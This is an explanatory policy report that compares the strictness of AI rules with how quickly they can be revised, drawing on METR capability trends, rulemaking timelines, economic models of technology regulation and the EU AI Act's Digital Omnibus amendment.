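# Does the speed of revising rules matter more than their strictness for fast-moving AI?

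## What strictness and speed of revision mean, and how fast AI moves

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through statutes, agency rules and guidance, and AI systems often change while officials are still drafting the rules. A rule can fail because it requires too little or because it is out of date, written for a different kind of system from the ones companies now sell. Lawyers and policy researchers disagree about which failure does more harm, and so about whether legislatures should focus on making rules strict or on making them quick to revise.

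The European Union has already had this argument in public. In late 2025, before its AI Act had come fully into force, the European Commission announced that it would revise the law, which binds companies that build or deploy AI across the whole economy. *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger of Oxford and Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich in The Regulatory Review, recounts the reaction. Commentators saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the move. Campaign groups such as Access Now and European Digital Rights, which had worked hard to get the Act passed, feared losing what they had won. Some people see learning in such a revision and others see surrender, because officials who can tighten a rule in three months can also weaken it in that time.

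### Two dimensions, four combinations

Strictness is how much a rule demands of those it covers and how heavily authorities enforce it. Revision speed is how quickly a regime changes its binding requirements after new evidence appears. The two can vary independently. A government that requires every AI developer to pass an outside safety test could rewrite the test each quarter, or write it into a statute and leave it unchanged for ten years.

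Public argument mostly sets strict, slow rules against lenient, quick ones. That contrast leaves out half of the possibilities:

| | Slow to revise | Quick to revise |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict** | The EU's AI Act | US controls on exports of advanced chips |
| **Lenient** | China's early regime for peer-to-peer lending (websites that match private lenders with borrowers) | The safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves |

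These placings are rough, and some parts of the AI Act are easier to change than others. A fair test also needs the neglected combinations, which are strict rules that can be revised quickly and lenient rules that are slow to revise. The AI Act and company frameworks differ in both strictness and speed of revision, so anyone who compares only those two cannot tell which difference produced the result.

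### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

The legal scholar Gary Marchant argued in 2011 that regulators face a "pacing problem", a gap that opens because technology changes exponentially and the law does not. Tekla Emborg applied the idea to the EU in *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The strongest evidence there comes from the drafting of the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal addressed systems built for specific purposes and had no definition of general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. Negotiators still disagreed about how to cover such models in the last weeks of talks in December 2023.

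Regulators can close a gap like this by speeding up, or governments can close it by slowing the technology down. Emborg concentrates on faster regulation but also wants policymakers to explore an "emergency brake" on developing or deploying highly capable AI. That would be a standby power, meaning authority granted in advance to stop or restrict an activity at once without writing a new rule.

Emborg also notes that Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, while ChatGPT took two months. These figures measure adoption, not capability, and are most relevant to a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, a government could change its course cheaply but knows too little about its effects to choose well. By the time the effects are clear, firms and ordinary users depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and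 expensive.

Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser use railways as an example of early ignorance. Authorities in the early days of steam worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the pressure vessels that were liable to explode. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) worry more about acting too late. They argue that by the time anyone properly understands what AI systems can do, it may be too late to intervene effectively. They expect AI to be a hard case because new abilities can appear suddenly. For example, OpenAI's o3 model solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions, where earlier models had managed 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao had predicted that AI would be unable to solve the problems for several years at least.

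Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser argue that the choice between acting blindly and acting too late is a false one, because it assumes a government gets only one attempt, when regulations can be changed as people learn more. This is a good answer to early ignorance, but it does less about entrenchment, since even a prompt amendment comes after society has reorganised around the product. They also concede that governance institutions tend to prefer stability to revision, so the revision may never happen.

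### Four ways to change what a rule does

People say "revision" for several different acts, and the speeds differ a great deal.

Rewriting the text is usually slowest. An ordinary EU law needs the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit. The Commission can change non-essential parts of a law without full legislation by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Emborg has high hopes for this route, but Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, describes delegated acts as slow in practice and often politicised in The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union’s AI Act*.

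The United States has faster ways to change some rules. A president can revoke an executive order alone, and Kolt and colleagues note that President Trump revoked the October 2023 AI order in January 2025. Agencies can also skip the usual advance notice of a proposed rule when they have "good cause". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 55 expedited rules in response to COVID-19, and agencies cited good cause for 41 of them. When agencies used "interim final" rules, they almost always invited public comment anyway. American law can therefore change quickly when officials recognise an emergency.

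A waiver lets one applicant depart from a rule without changing the rule's text. An agency can often decide on a waiver without reopening the rule, which still binds everyone else.

Officials can also reinterpret a rule's wording. Emborg suggests that vague terms in the AI Act's list of high-risk uses would let the Commission clarify them later through guidelines. But companies then cannot be sure in advance what the law requires. Emborg replies that the EU is investing billions in AI anyway, which does not really answer the objection, because public investment does not make it clearer whether a company's product is legal.

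Finally, an authority can change how it enforces the same binding requirements, by inspecting more firms or by not pursuing some violations. This may take days. Because strictness includes enforcement, companies can face a stricter or looser regime even when no rule has been amended. Counting amendments alone will not capture these changes.

### How fast AI moves

The most widely cited measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, that the model is predicted to complete with a given reliability. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs the AI on each task six times and fits a curve relating success to human time. The fitted log-odds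 of success are *a* − *b* log *t*, where *t* is the human time, and the 50% horizon is the value of *t* that makes this expression zero. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than how long the model works on them. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes much sooner than a person would.

Time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, gives the newest reported figure, a faster doubling time of four months for METR's original plot. It also reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially in the November 2026 update. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by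 the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at roughly 12 hours, up from about five for the model Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the exact values. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and in May 2026 METR warned that its suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*,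 also found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The tasks also leave out some kinds of work, since most have answers that a computer can check. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended work. Newsroom America reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

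*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with data from inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated on METR's scale were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, which infers horizons from scores on a different index. Still, the gap suggests that how quickly a rule needs revising may depend on what it covers. Cybersecurity is one of METR's own domains, so a rule on AI hacking has to keep up with something close to the measured trend, while there may be more time to revise a rule on AI in hiring.

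### How fast law moves

Estimates of how long US federal rules take to make vary widely. In 2009, GAO found that 16 rules took an average of about four years, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of 401 days, counting from the first notice of a proposed rule in the government's published agenda and excluding the effect of lawsuits. According to The Regulatory Review's *Scholars laud rulemaking’s efficiency*, the scholars Yackee and Yackee also concluded that rulemaking takes "remarkably little time".

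The average time to make a rule depends heavily on which rules one counts. *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, by the advocacy group Public Citizen, found that economically significant rules, which need a cost-benefit analysis and often a long White House review, took 41% longer than average. They took 4.4 years when the agency also asked for comments before proposing a rule. Safety+Health's *Public Citizen*, an article on the same research, gives an average of 2.4 years for economically significant rules and 3.8 years for those finished in 2016. A binding federal rule on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, would very likely count as economically significant, so the longer figures are the better guide.

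The EU's AI Act took about 40 months to go from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024, and many of its duties applied only later. This is a single, heavily contested law, so its timeline should not be treated as an average.

The table shows how many times longer METR's time horizon would become over each of these lawmaking periods if it doubled every four months, as it has recently, or every seven months, which is close to the long-run rate.

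| Procedure | Duration | Growth, doubling every 4 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule, median (Cato Institute) | 13 months | about 10 times | about 4 times |
| US economically significant rule, average (Safety+Health) | 2.4 years | about 150 times | about 17 times |
| EU AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 40 months | about 1,000 times | about 50 times |
| US case-study rules, average (GAO) | 4 years | about 4,000 times | about 115 times |

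These figures are simple multiplications, not forecasts. A rule also doesn't necessarily fail when capability doubles. A duty to report serious accidents may work as well for a strong model as for a weak one, while a list of forbidden applications may miss the first product its drafters did not foresee. The important measure is a rule's safety margin, which is how far capability can grow beyond its level at drafting before the rule stops being adequate. Still, even the slower estimate of AI progress and the quickest estimate of rulemaking together imply a fourfold change between first notice and final text.

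### Wait, set limits early, or keep adjusting

The policy analyst Will Rinehart argues that because laws are hard to reverse, it is valuable for legislatures to wait until more is known. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser attribute a similar position to Silicon Valley libertarians and compare it to letting pollution run its course before starting to clean up. Inaction also shapes how a technology develops.

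Others want firm limits before harm occurs. The best-known demand for this is the open letter of March 2023, signed by thousands of people, which called for a moratorium on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Kolt and colleagues do not endorse a particular ban, but they give a reason to act early. They point out that lockdowns and border closures work best before a disease has spread, which is also when officials know least about it. If harms from AI can cascade in the same way, the case for strong intervention may weaken as the evidence improves. Kolt and colleagues also want rules to adapt afterwards, so one programme can include both early limits and later revision.

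Schrepel, like Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser, puts continuous adjustment first. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser want regulators to gather evidence throughout a rule's life and to improve how they learn from it. Schrepel's more mechanical proposal is to collect data on a law's effects and require lawmakers to revise it when the data exceed thresholds fixed in advance, such as a number of reported incidents or a level of compliance cost for small firms. This would fill a gap that Kolt and colleagues found in American, Chinese and European frameworks, which all allow for change without specifying what information should prompt it. But the choice of trigger matters a lot. The number of reported incidents rises only after something has gone wrong, which is too late for anyone who expects the first serious incident to be irreversible.

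## How strictness and revision speed trade off in simple models

Simple arithmetic can show how much stricter a slow legislature's rules would need to be to make up for its slowness. The model here is only an illustration. Nobody has measured its quantities for a real law, so how they relate matters more than their exact values.

### A margin, a cycle and a lag

Suppose AI capability doubles every *d* months, and a rule has an *M*-fold safety margin, measured from the level of capability on the day officials gathered their evidence. The margin lasts *d* × log₂(*M*) months. If capability doubles every six months, an eightfold margin lasts for three doublings, or 18 months.

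Officials bring a new version of the rule into effect every *T* months, which is the revision cycle. Each version relies on evidence that is already *L* months old on the day it takes effect, which is the evidence lag. So the evidence behind a rule is *L* months old on the rule's first day and *T* + *L* months old on its last. The rule never lapses if

*T* + *L* ≤ *d* × log₂(*M*).

Six months is a reasonable value for *d*. METR's time horizons have doubled every four to seven months, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s.

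At that rate, a four-year cycle needs a margin of 256 even with no evidence lag, because 48 months contain eight doublings. A yearly cycle with a six-month lag needs a margin of only 8. If officials write both rules when the best models can complete one-hour tasks, the yearly rule has to stay adequate until models can do a full day's work, and the four-year rule until they can do more than six weeks' work. These margins are sensitive to the doubling time. With *d* = 4, the four-year margin rises to about 4,000 and the yearly margin to about 23. With *d* = 7, they fall to about 116 and 6.

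If the margin is too small, the rule fails for the last part of every cycle. With a four-year cycle, a six-month lag and a margin of 8, the rule works for its first year and is inadequate for the next three. A long evidence lag is worse, because the margin can run out before the rule takes effect. If the evidence is two years old by then, a margin of 8 is already used up, and officials would never catch up even if they revised the rule every month.

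Making a rule stricter extends the period it covers only slowly, because that period grows with the logarithm of the margin. Doubling the margin, whether from 8 to 16 or from 256 to 512, adds one doubling time, which here is six months. To cover twice as long a period, a legislature has to square the margin. Cutting six months from the cycle or the lag halves the margin that the rule needs.

This arithmetic is weaker evidence against strict rules than it seems, because a light reporting duty can have a larger margin than a demanding rule. The logarithm is the biggest problem when a rule's requirements have to rise with capability, for example when a company must show that its security could withstand an attack by its own model.

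### When capability jumps past the margin

Now suppose capability jumps at a random moment to a level beyond the rule's margin. Officials can respond in the next revision for which they are still gathering evidence. On average, they will stop gathering it *T*/2 months after the jump, and the revision will take effect *L* months later. Exposure, the time people spend with an inadequate rule, therefore averages *T*/2 + *L* months and ranges from *L* to *T* + *L*.

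| Revision cycle | Evidence lag | Margin needed for steady growth (*d* = 6) | Mean exposure after a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 8 | 12 months |
| 1 year | 2 years | 64 | 30 months |
| 4 years | none | 256 | 24 months |
| 4 years | 6 months | 512 | 30 months |
| 4 years | 2 years | 4,096 | 48 months |

A regime that revises its rules every year using two-year-old evidence leaves people exposed for as long, on average, as one that revises every four years using six-month-old evidence. Cutting a month from the delay between gathering evidence and acting on it reduces average exposure twice as much as cutting a month from the revision cycle, so a legislature that wants to be quick should probably look at that delay first.

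*M* does not appear in the formula for exposure. A wider margin makes a jump less likely to exceed it, but does not shorten the exposure if one does.

Whether speed or strictness matters more depends on the harm. The case for speed is strongest for harms like fraud. If a new model makes fraud easier, the losses build up month by month, so halving the time people are exposed roughly halves the damage, and banks or courts can repay at least some of the victims.

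If a single event would be irreversible, the risk depends on the chance that it happens before the revision arrives. With a constant monthly hazard *h*, that chance over *x* months is 1 − e^(−*hx*). At a hazard of 0.01 a month, cutting the exposure from 12 months to six reduces the chance of disaster from about 11% to 6%, so speed still helps a great deal. At a hazard of 0.5 a month, the same cut reduces it only from 99.8% to 95%. Irreversibility therefore favours a margin set in advance most strongly when the disaster would follow soon after the jump, because almost all of the protection then has to come from rules or powers that exist before the jump.

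### What strictness and revision cost

A wide margin burdens companies and their customers from the first day, whether or not the jump ever comes. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies this in a model of a company that divides its computing power between customers, research on capability and research on safety. The regulator wants to cap the monthly hazard of catastrophe at around 1%. Without protection, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the cap. Safety research would have to halve the hazard nearly six times, which would take at least 17 months even if the company did nothing else.

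In one policy Gan considers, the company does its safety research first and then follows its original development path. In the weakest case where the policy's guarantees still hold, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services. Gan also finds that a pause cannot undo an earlier breach of the cap, just as revising a rule cannot undo a disaster that has already happened. The exact figures deserve little weight, because Gan took the inputs from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody knows how productive safety research is.

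Revising a rule also means that companies have to learn the new version, and officials can make the rule worse. Suppose each revision has a 5% chance of being a mistake, such as dropping a test that was working. Over 12 years, a regime that revises every year has a 46% chance of making at least one mistake, compared with 14% for one that revises every four years. But the yearly regime can correct a mistake after one year, while the slower one has to wait four. The expected time under a mistaken rule is therefore the same for both, about seven months.

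So frequent revision does no extra harm on balance if officials can undo their mistakes and don't make more of them by hurrying, but neither condition is safe to assume. If officials wrongly let a company publish the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that determine how it behaves), they can't recall the copies by tightening the rule a year later. The number of chances to make the mistake is then what matters, and the yearly regime has four times as many. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to be wary of quick loosening as well as slow tightening. Officials could make fewer mistakes by checking the evidence for longer, but that lengthens *L*.

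### Speed limits that change with the evidence

The margin model takes the growth of capability as given. Economists have also asked how fast a regulator should let a company develop a technology when nobody yet knows whether it is dangerous. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) contains the result closest to the question of strictness and speed.

Koh and Sanguanmoo of MIT distinguish two ways of learning about a technology. People learn by doing when a company scales the technology up and its effects become visible. They learn by waiting when time alone brings information, for instance because a side effect takes years to appear. Learning by doing may irreversibly scale up something harmful, while learning by waiting delays the benefits.

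In the model, the technology is either good or bad for society, and a firm decides in each period how far to scale it. The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the losses. The firm also knows at least as much as the regulator, who doesn't know how the firm learns.

An adaptive speed limit is a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator resets in every period. The firm faces no penalty at or below the cap and an infinite penalty above it. The best cap is the scale the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology and had only its own information. The cap rises if the news is good and stays the same if the news is bad, but it never falls because the model has no way to reverse a technology.

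Theorem 1 states that this policy gives the best worst-case guarantee. Whatever the firm knows, and however keen on risk it is within the limits of the model, no other policy can promise society more. The proof has two halves:

- The firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. The regulator then can't do better than steering the technology itself, so no policy can guarantee more than that.
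- The firm might know more, and might choose to stay below the cap. But it likes risk more than society does, so if even the firm thinks it worth holding back, society gains from its caution too. The regulator ends up at least as well off as if it had been steering.

Theorem 2 is about whether the regulator will stick to its policy. Some policies look good at the start, but the regulator will later be tempted to abandon them, and a firm that foresees this can exploit it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that provides the guarantee of Theorem 1 and gives the regulator no reason to abandon it later. This matters for AI because legislatures can't easily bind their successors.

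The theorems support a hard limit that officials revise often. But they don't show that quick regulators do better than slow ones, because Koh and Sanguanmoo assume a regulator that updates the cap every period on current information. In the margin model's terms, *T* is one period and *L* is zero. A regulator with older evidence could still choose the best cap for what it knew, but it could never guarantee more than a better-informed one and would probably guarantee less.

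The model also needs a regulator who can measure the technology's scale and enforce a hard cap on it. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would monitor them. They also think the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling has taught people a great deal. That is a point in favour of a cap that can rise, because a cap fixed in 2023 would have prevented much of that learning.

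Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), dealt only with learning by doing. The best policy in that paper combined a fixed tax on risky research with a hard quota on experiments. They compared this to a regulatory sandbox, where chosen firms test products under supervision, with relaxed rules or tailored guidance.

### Whether people can learn without using the technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a more cautious conclusion. They model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. They find it best to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors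 where it could do the least damage and speeding up only once a disaster looks unlikely.

Their most surprising result is that if the potential damage is large, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and when the benefits are growing quickly, most of them lie in the future, so a short delay sacrifices little. In their example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors using the technology couldn't switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

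The model's weak point is its assumption that news about the danger arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a simplification and defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that harms show up only through use, so people learn nothing about them by waiting.

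Gans's model has two periods, and a planner who sees harm in the first can stop using AI in the second. Suppose the benefit is 1 per period, the damage is 4 if AI proves harmful, and the planner values the second period at 90% of the first. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If full adoption in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful, that threshold rises to about 39% under Gans's payoff equation. A planner who expects AI to do more harm than good may therefore still want to adopt it at once, because learning whether it is harmful can justify an expected loss in the first period.

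The answer changes if nobody can undo adoption. A planner who is optimistic about AI should then hold back in the first period, and a pessimistic one may want to try a little of it to learn.

Gans's argument for going faster is good for ordinary harms, and people often use it to support light regulation, but it relies on quick revision. In the model, the planner sees the harm at the end of the first period and withdraws AI at the start of the second, with no lag. If a legislature takes four years to respond, the temporary loss lasts four years, and the product may be entrenched by then. A lenient regime that revises slowly therefore allows the harm but loses the benefit of learning about it early.

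### Testing first and deciding later

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) look for a compromise between waiting and full release. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release its product to everyone or must beta test it on a limited number of users. After the test, the regulator either approves a wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. Anthropic did something similar voluntarily in April 2026, when it gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks before releasing it more widely.

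Guerreiro and colleagues argue that a tax equal to the harm, economists' usual remedy for this kind of problem, fails here because developers tend to be more optimistic than regulators and only the developers know how optimistic they are. If the tax comes after the harm, an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases too much. If it comes before the harm, the regulator has to adjust it to what the developer believes, so developers can pay less by pretending to be pessimistic. A cap on the number of users avoids both problems because it applies to all developers, whatever they believe.

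The second stage, testing, is useful only if the regulator can still withdraw the product. When release is irreversible, the model has no testing stage, and the regulator allows products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbids the rest. The first decision then matters far more, because no later decision can correct it.

The main objection is that Guerreiro and colleagues judge welfare by the regulator's beliefs. If the developers are right and the regulator is too pessimistic, the "optimal" policy blocks useful products. They acknowledge other problems, including that dominant firms may capture the regulator and that social harm is hard to measure. Their conclusions have also changed since the first version of the paper, in which Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that testing or regulatory approval was insufficient and recommended combining mandatory tests with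 liability for harm. Conclusions that change this much between versions of one model are a weak basis for choosing between real regimes.

### The case for waiting to legislate

All of these models allow a regulator to act at once. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) defends waiting by using the idea of a real option from finance. A company that could build a factory now has the right to build it later instead, and that right is valuable because the company may learn something in the meantime. A legislature that could pass an AI bill is in the same position.

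Suppose a law costs companies 100 to comply with, and they can't recover the money if the legislature repeals it. The law is equally likely to turn out to be worth 240 or nothing. Passing it now has an expected value of 20. Waiting until its worth is known, and passing it only if it is worth 240, has an expected value of 70. Waiting is therefore worth 50, minus whatever harm occurs in the meantime.

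If companies could recover their costs on repeal, the legislature could pass the law at once, repeal it if it failed, and get the 70 without waiting. So the case for waiting depends on how hard laws are to reverse. *Regulatory real options*, from the Utah research centre CGO, cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that 67.4% of US regulations had never been updated. That supports the premise that laws are hard to reverse, although some of those rules may not have needed updating.

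The main objection is that harm can be irreversible too. CGO quotes draft guidance in which the White House budget office warned that delay may be especially costly when a rule protects against irreversible harm. CGO replies that irreversibility is a feature of regulation in general, which is true but doesn't show that irreversible regulation is worse than irreversible harm. Rinehart answers that waiting doesn't leave AI ungoverned, since the federal government already has more than 500 relevant regulations, standards and other documents, as well as powers to protect consumers and recall products. For existential risks, Rinehart considers detection more important than prevention. This is hard to accept for a danger that develops quickly, because detecting it does little good if the government then needs years to write a rule.

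Environmental economists have studied the two kinds of irreversibility together. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, models a policy that has sunk costs and prevents irreversible damage. The sunk costs are a reason to wait, while the damage is a reason to act. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, notes that the reason to wait is often stronger, and that political inflexibility adds to it. If this carries over to AI, a legislature whose laws are hard to amend has good reason to pass weaker laws, or to pass them later. Making laws easier to revise would then also make it easier to pass strict ones early.

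Lawmakers can also make a rule less likely to go out of date by making it less precise. Obidzinski and Deffains (2006), in *Real Options Theory for Law Makers*, find that the more precise a rule is, the more a lawmaker gains by waiting to adopt it. A broad duty to take reasonable care needs less foresight than a list of required tests, so a legislature can safely adopt it sooner. But companies then have to guess what the duty means until a court or regulator tells them.

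## The EU AI Act: demanding duties and an early amendment

The EU has substantially changed its AI Act twice, once while it was still a bill and once just under two years after it entered into force. Those changes are the best evidence so far of how fast the EU can revise a demanding AI law and what prompts it to do so.

The Act bans some practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. Its heaviest continuing duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit. Companies that sell these systems must manage their risks, meet quality criteria for training data, keep detailed technical documentation and monitor the systems after sale.

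### How ChatGPT broke the 2021 draft

The Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, such as healthcare, education or policing, and set duties to match the risk of each. The drafters hoped categories based on use would stay valid as the technology changed.

In *Adaptive Regulation*, Schrepel (2026) explains why ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, did not fit this scheme. The same model can help with a medical diagnosis, which is high-risk, write a story, which is not, and produce code whose risk depends on where someone uses it. Because it has no single intended purpose, no category covered it, even on a generous reading. Lawmakers therefore added a separate chapter on general-purpose models, with duties that depend on a model's capabilities rather than its purpose.

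Schrepel argues that this repair was possible only because the Act had not yet passed. If the EU had adopted it before November 2022, the purpose-based scheme would have become law before general-purpose models became commercially important.

Although lawmakers could still amend the bill when ChatGPT was released, the new duties did not begin to apply until 2 August 2025, 32 months later. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models for another year. If METR's time horizons double every seven months, they grow about 24-fold in 32 months.

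### Six ways to change the Act

Now that the Act is in force, the EU has six main ways to change what it requires or to prepare a change.

| Channel | What it can change | What it cannot change | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | How the Commission reads the Act | The text, or how courts read it | No outside approval |
| Code of practice | Practical steps for meeting a duty | The duty itself | No formal act of approval since July 2026 |
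| Delegated act | The compute threshold, the list of high-risk uses, documentation rules | The definition of an AI system, the list of banned practices | Three to six months for objections, after drafting |
| Full legislation | Anything in the Act | | 8 months for the 2026 amendment, 40 for the Act itself |
| Harmonised standard | Technical detail that earns a presumption of compliance | The duty itself | 41 months from request to first standard |
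| Article 112 review | Nothing directly | | Yearly for some parts, every four years for others |

Guidelines and codes of practice are quick to issue and revise because they have little binding force. The Commission published guidelines on general-purpose models in July 2025, weeks before the duties applied. It can rewrite them at any time, though a court can still disagree with them. Codes of practice became easier to revise in 2026, because the Commission no longer needs an implementing act to approve one and instead publicly assesses whether the code is adequate. The recitals of the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), justify this change by the codes' "limited legal effect". Following a code does not give a company a legal presumption of compliance.

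A company that follows a harmonised standard does gain that presumption, so companies have been waiting for the standards. The EU uses standards so that engineers can settle technical details without waiting for lawmakers, but these standards were so late that lawmakers had to wait for them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, recounts the delays. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, when the rest were still in development. It took slightly longer to arrive than the Act took to go from proposal to entry into force.

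Delegated acts are the most important middle route. The Commission drafts one and consults experts from the member states, and then Parliament and the Council have three months to object. Either can extend that period by three months, and both can shorten it by saying early that they will not object. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts at any time. That power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

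The Commission can add uses to the Act's high-risk list within the existing areas, but lawmakers did not let it redefine "AI system" or ban new practices on its own. Those changes need full legislation, which only the Commission can propose.

*Article 112*, the Act's review clause, requires the European Commission to evaluate the law but does not itself change it. The Commission must consider once a year whether to amend the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. It must evaluate broader matters by August 2028 and every four years after. The Commission has adopted its first yearly report, but Parliament and the Council must still approve any change to the list of banned practices.

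### A threshold that the Commission can move

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that such a training run cost tens of millions of euros and said that only a handful of companies were developing such models.

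A developer whose model crosses the threshold must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks it poses. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the developer has to notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The Act's drafters considered this reasonable because companies allocate computing power long before they finish training.

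The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, and must do so when necessary for it to reflect the state of the art. The Act gives two examples of what might make a change necessary, algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware, and these can justify opposite changes. Better hardware makes 10²⁵ operations cheaper, so more companies exceed the threshold, which is a reason to raise it if officials want to single out the most advanced models. Better algorithms let a developer build an equally capable model with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower it.

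The Digital Omnibus did not change the threshold, and the official text in the European Commission's *Article 51* still sets it at 10²⁵. If training compute has kept doubling about every six months, the largest models now use about 25 times as much as they did when the Act entered into force in August 2024. The threshold therefore covers a growing number of models that are no longer near the frontier. Slow revision has made the rule stricter in practice, because more developers owe the duties each year even though no official decided that they should.

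Bigger models will all exceed the threshold, but more efficient ones may not. The threshold also counts only the computation used in training, so it leaves out any gain from letting a model compute for longer when it answers.

Two exceptions make the fixed threshold less of a problem. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer above it can argue that its model poses no such risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the developer's argument must rest on the model's capabilities. These exceptions let officials correct individual errors without amending anything. But if most new models need an exception, the Commission will have to decide case by case, which is also slow.

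### The Digital Omnibus

An omnibus is a law that amends several others at once. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, 2026). Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). The Council adopted it on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied.

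The main change was to delay those duties:

| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Labelling of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on "nudifier" apps | No such ban | 2 December 2026 |

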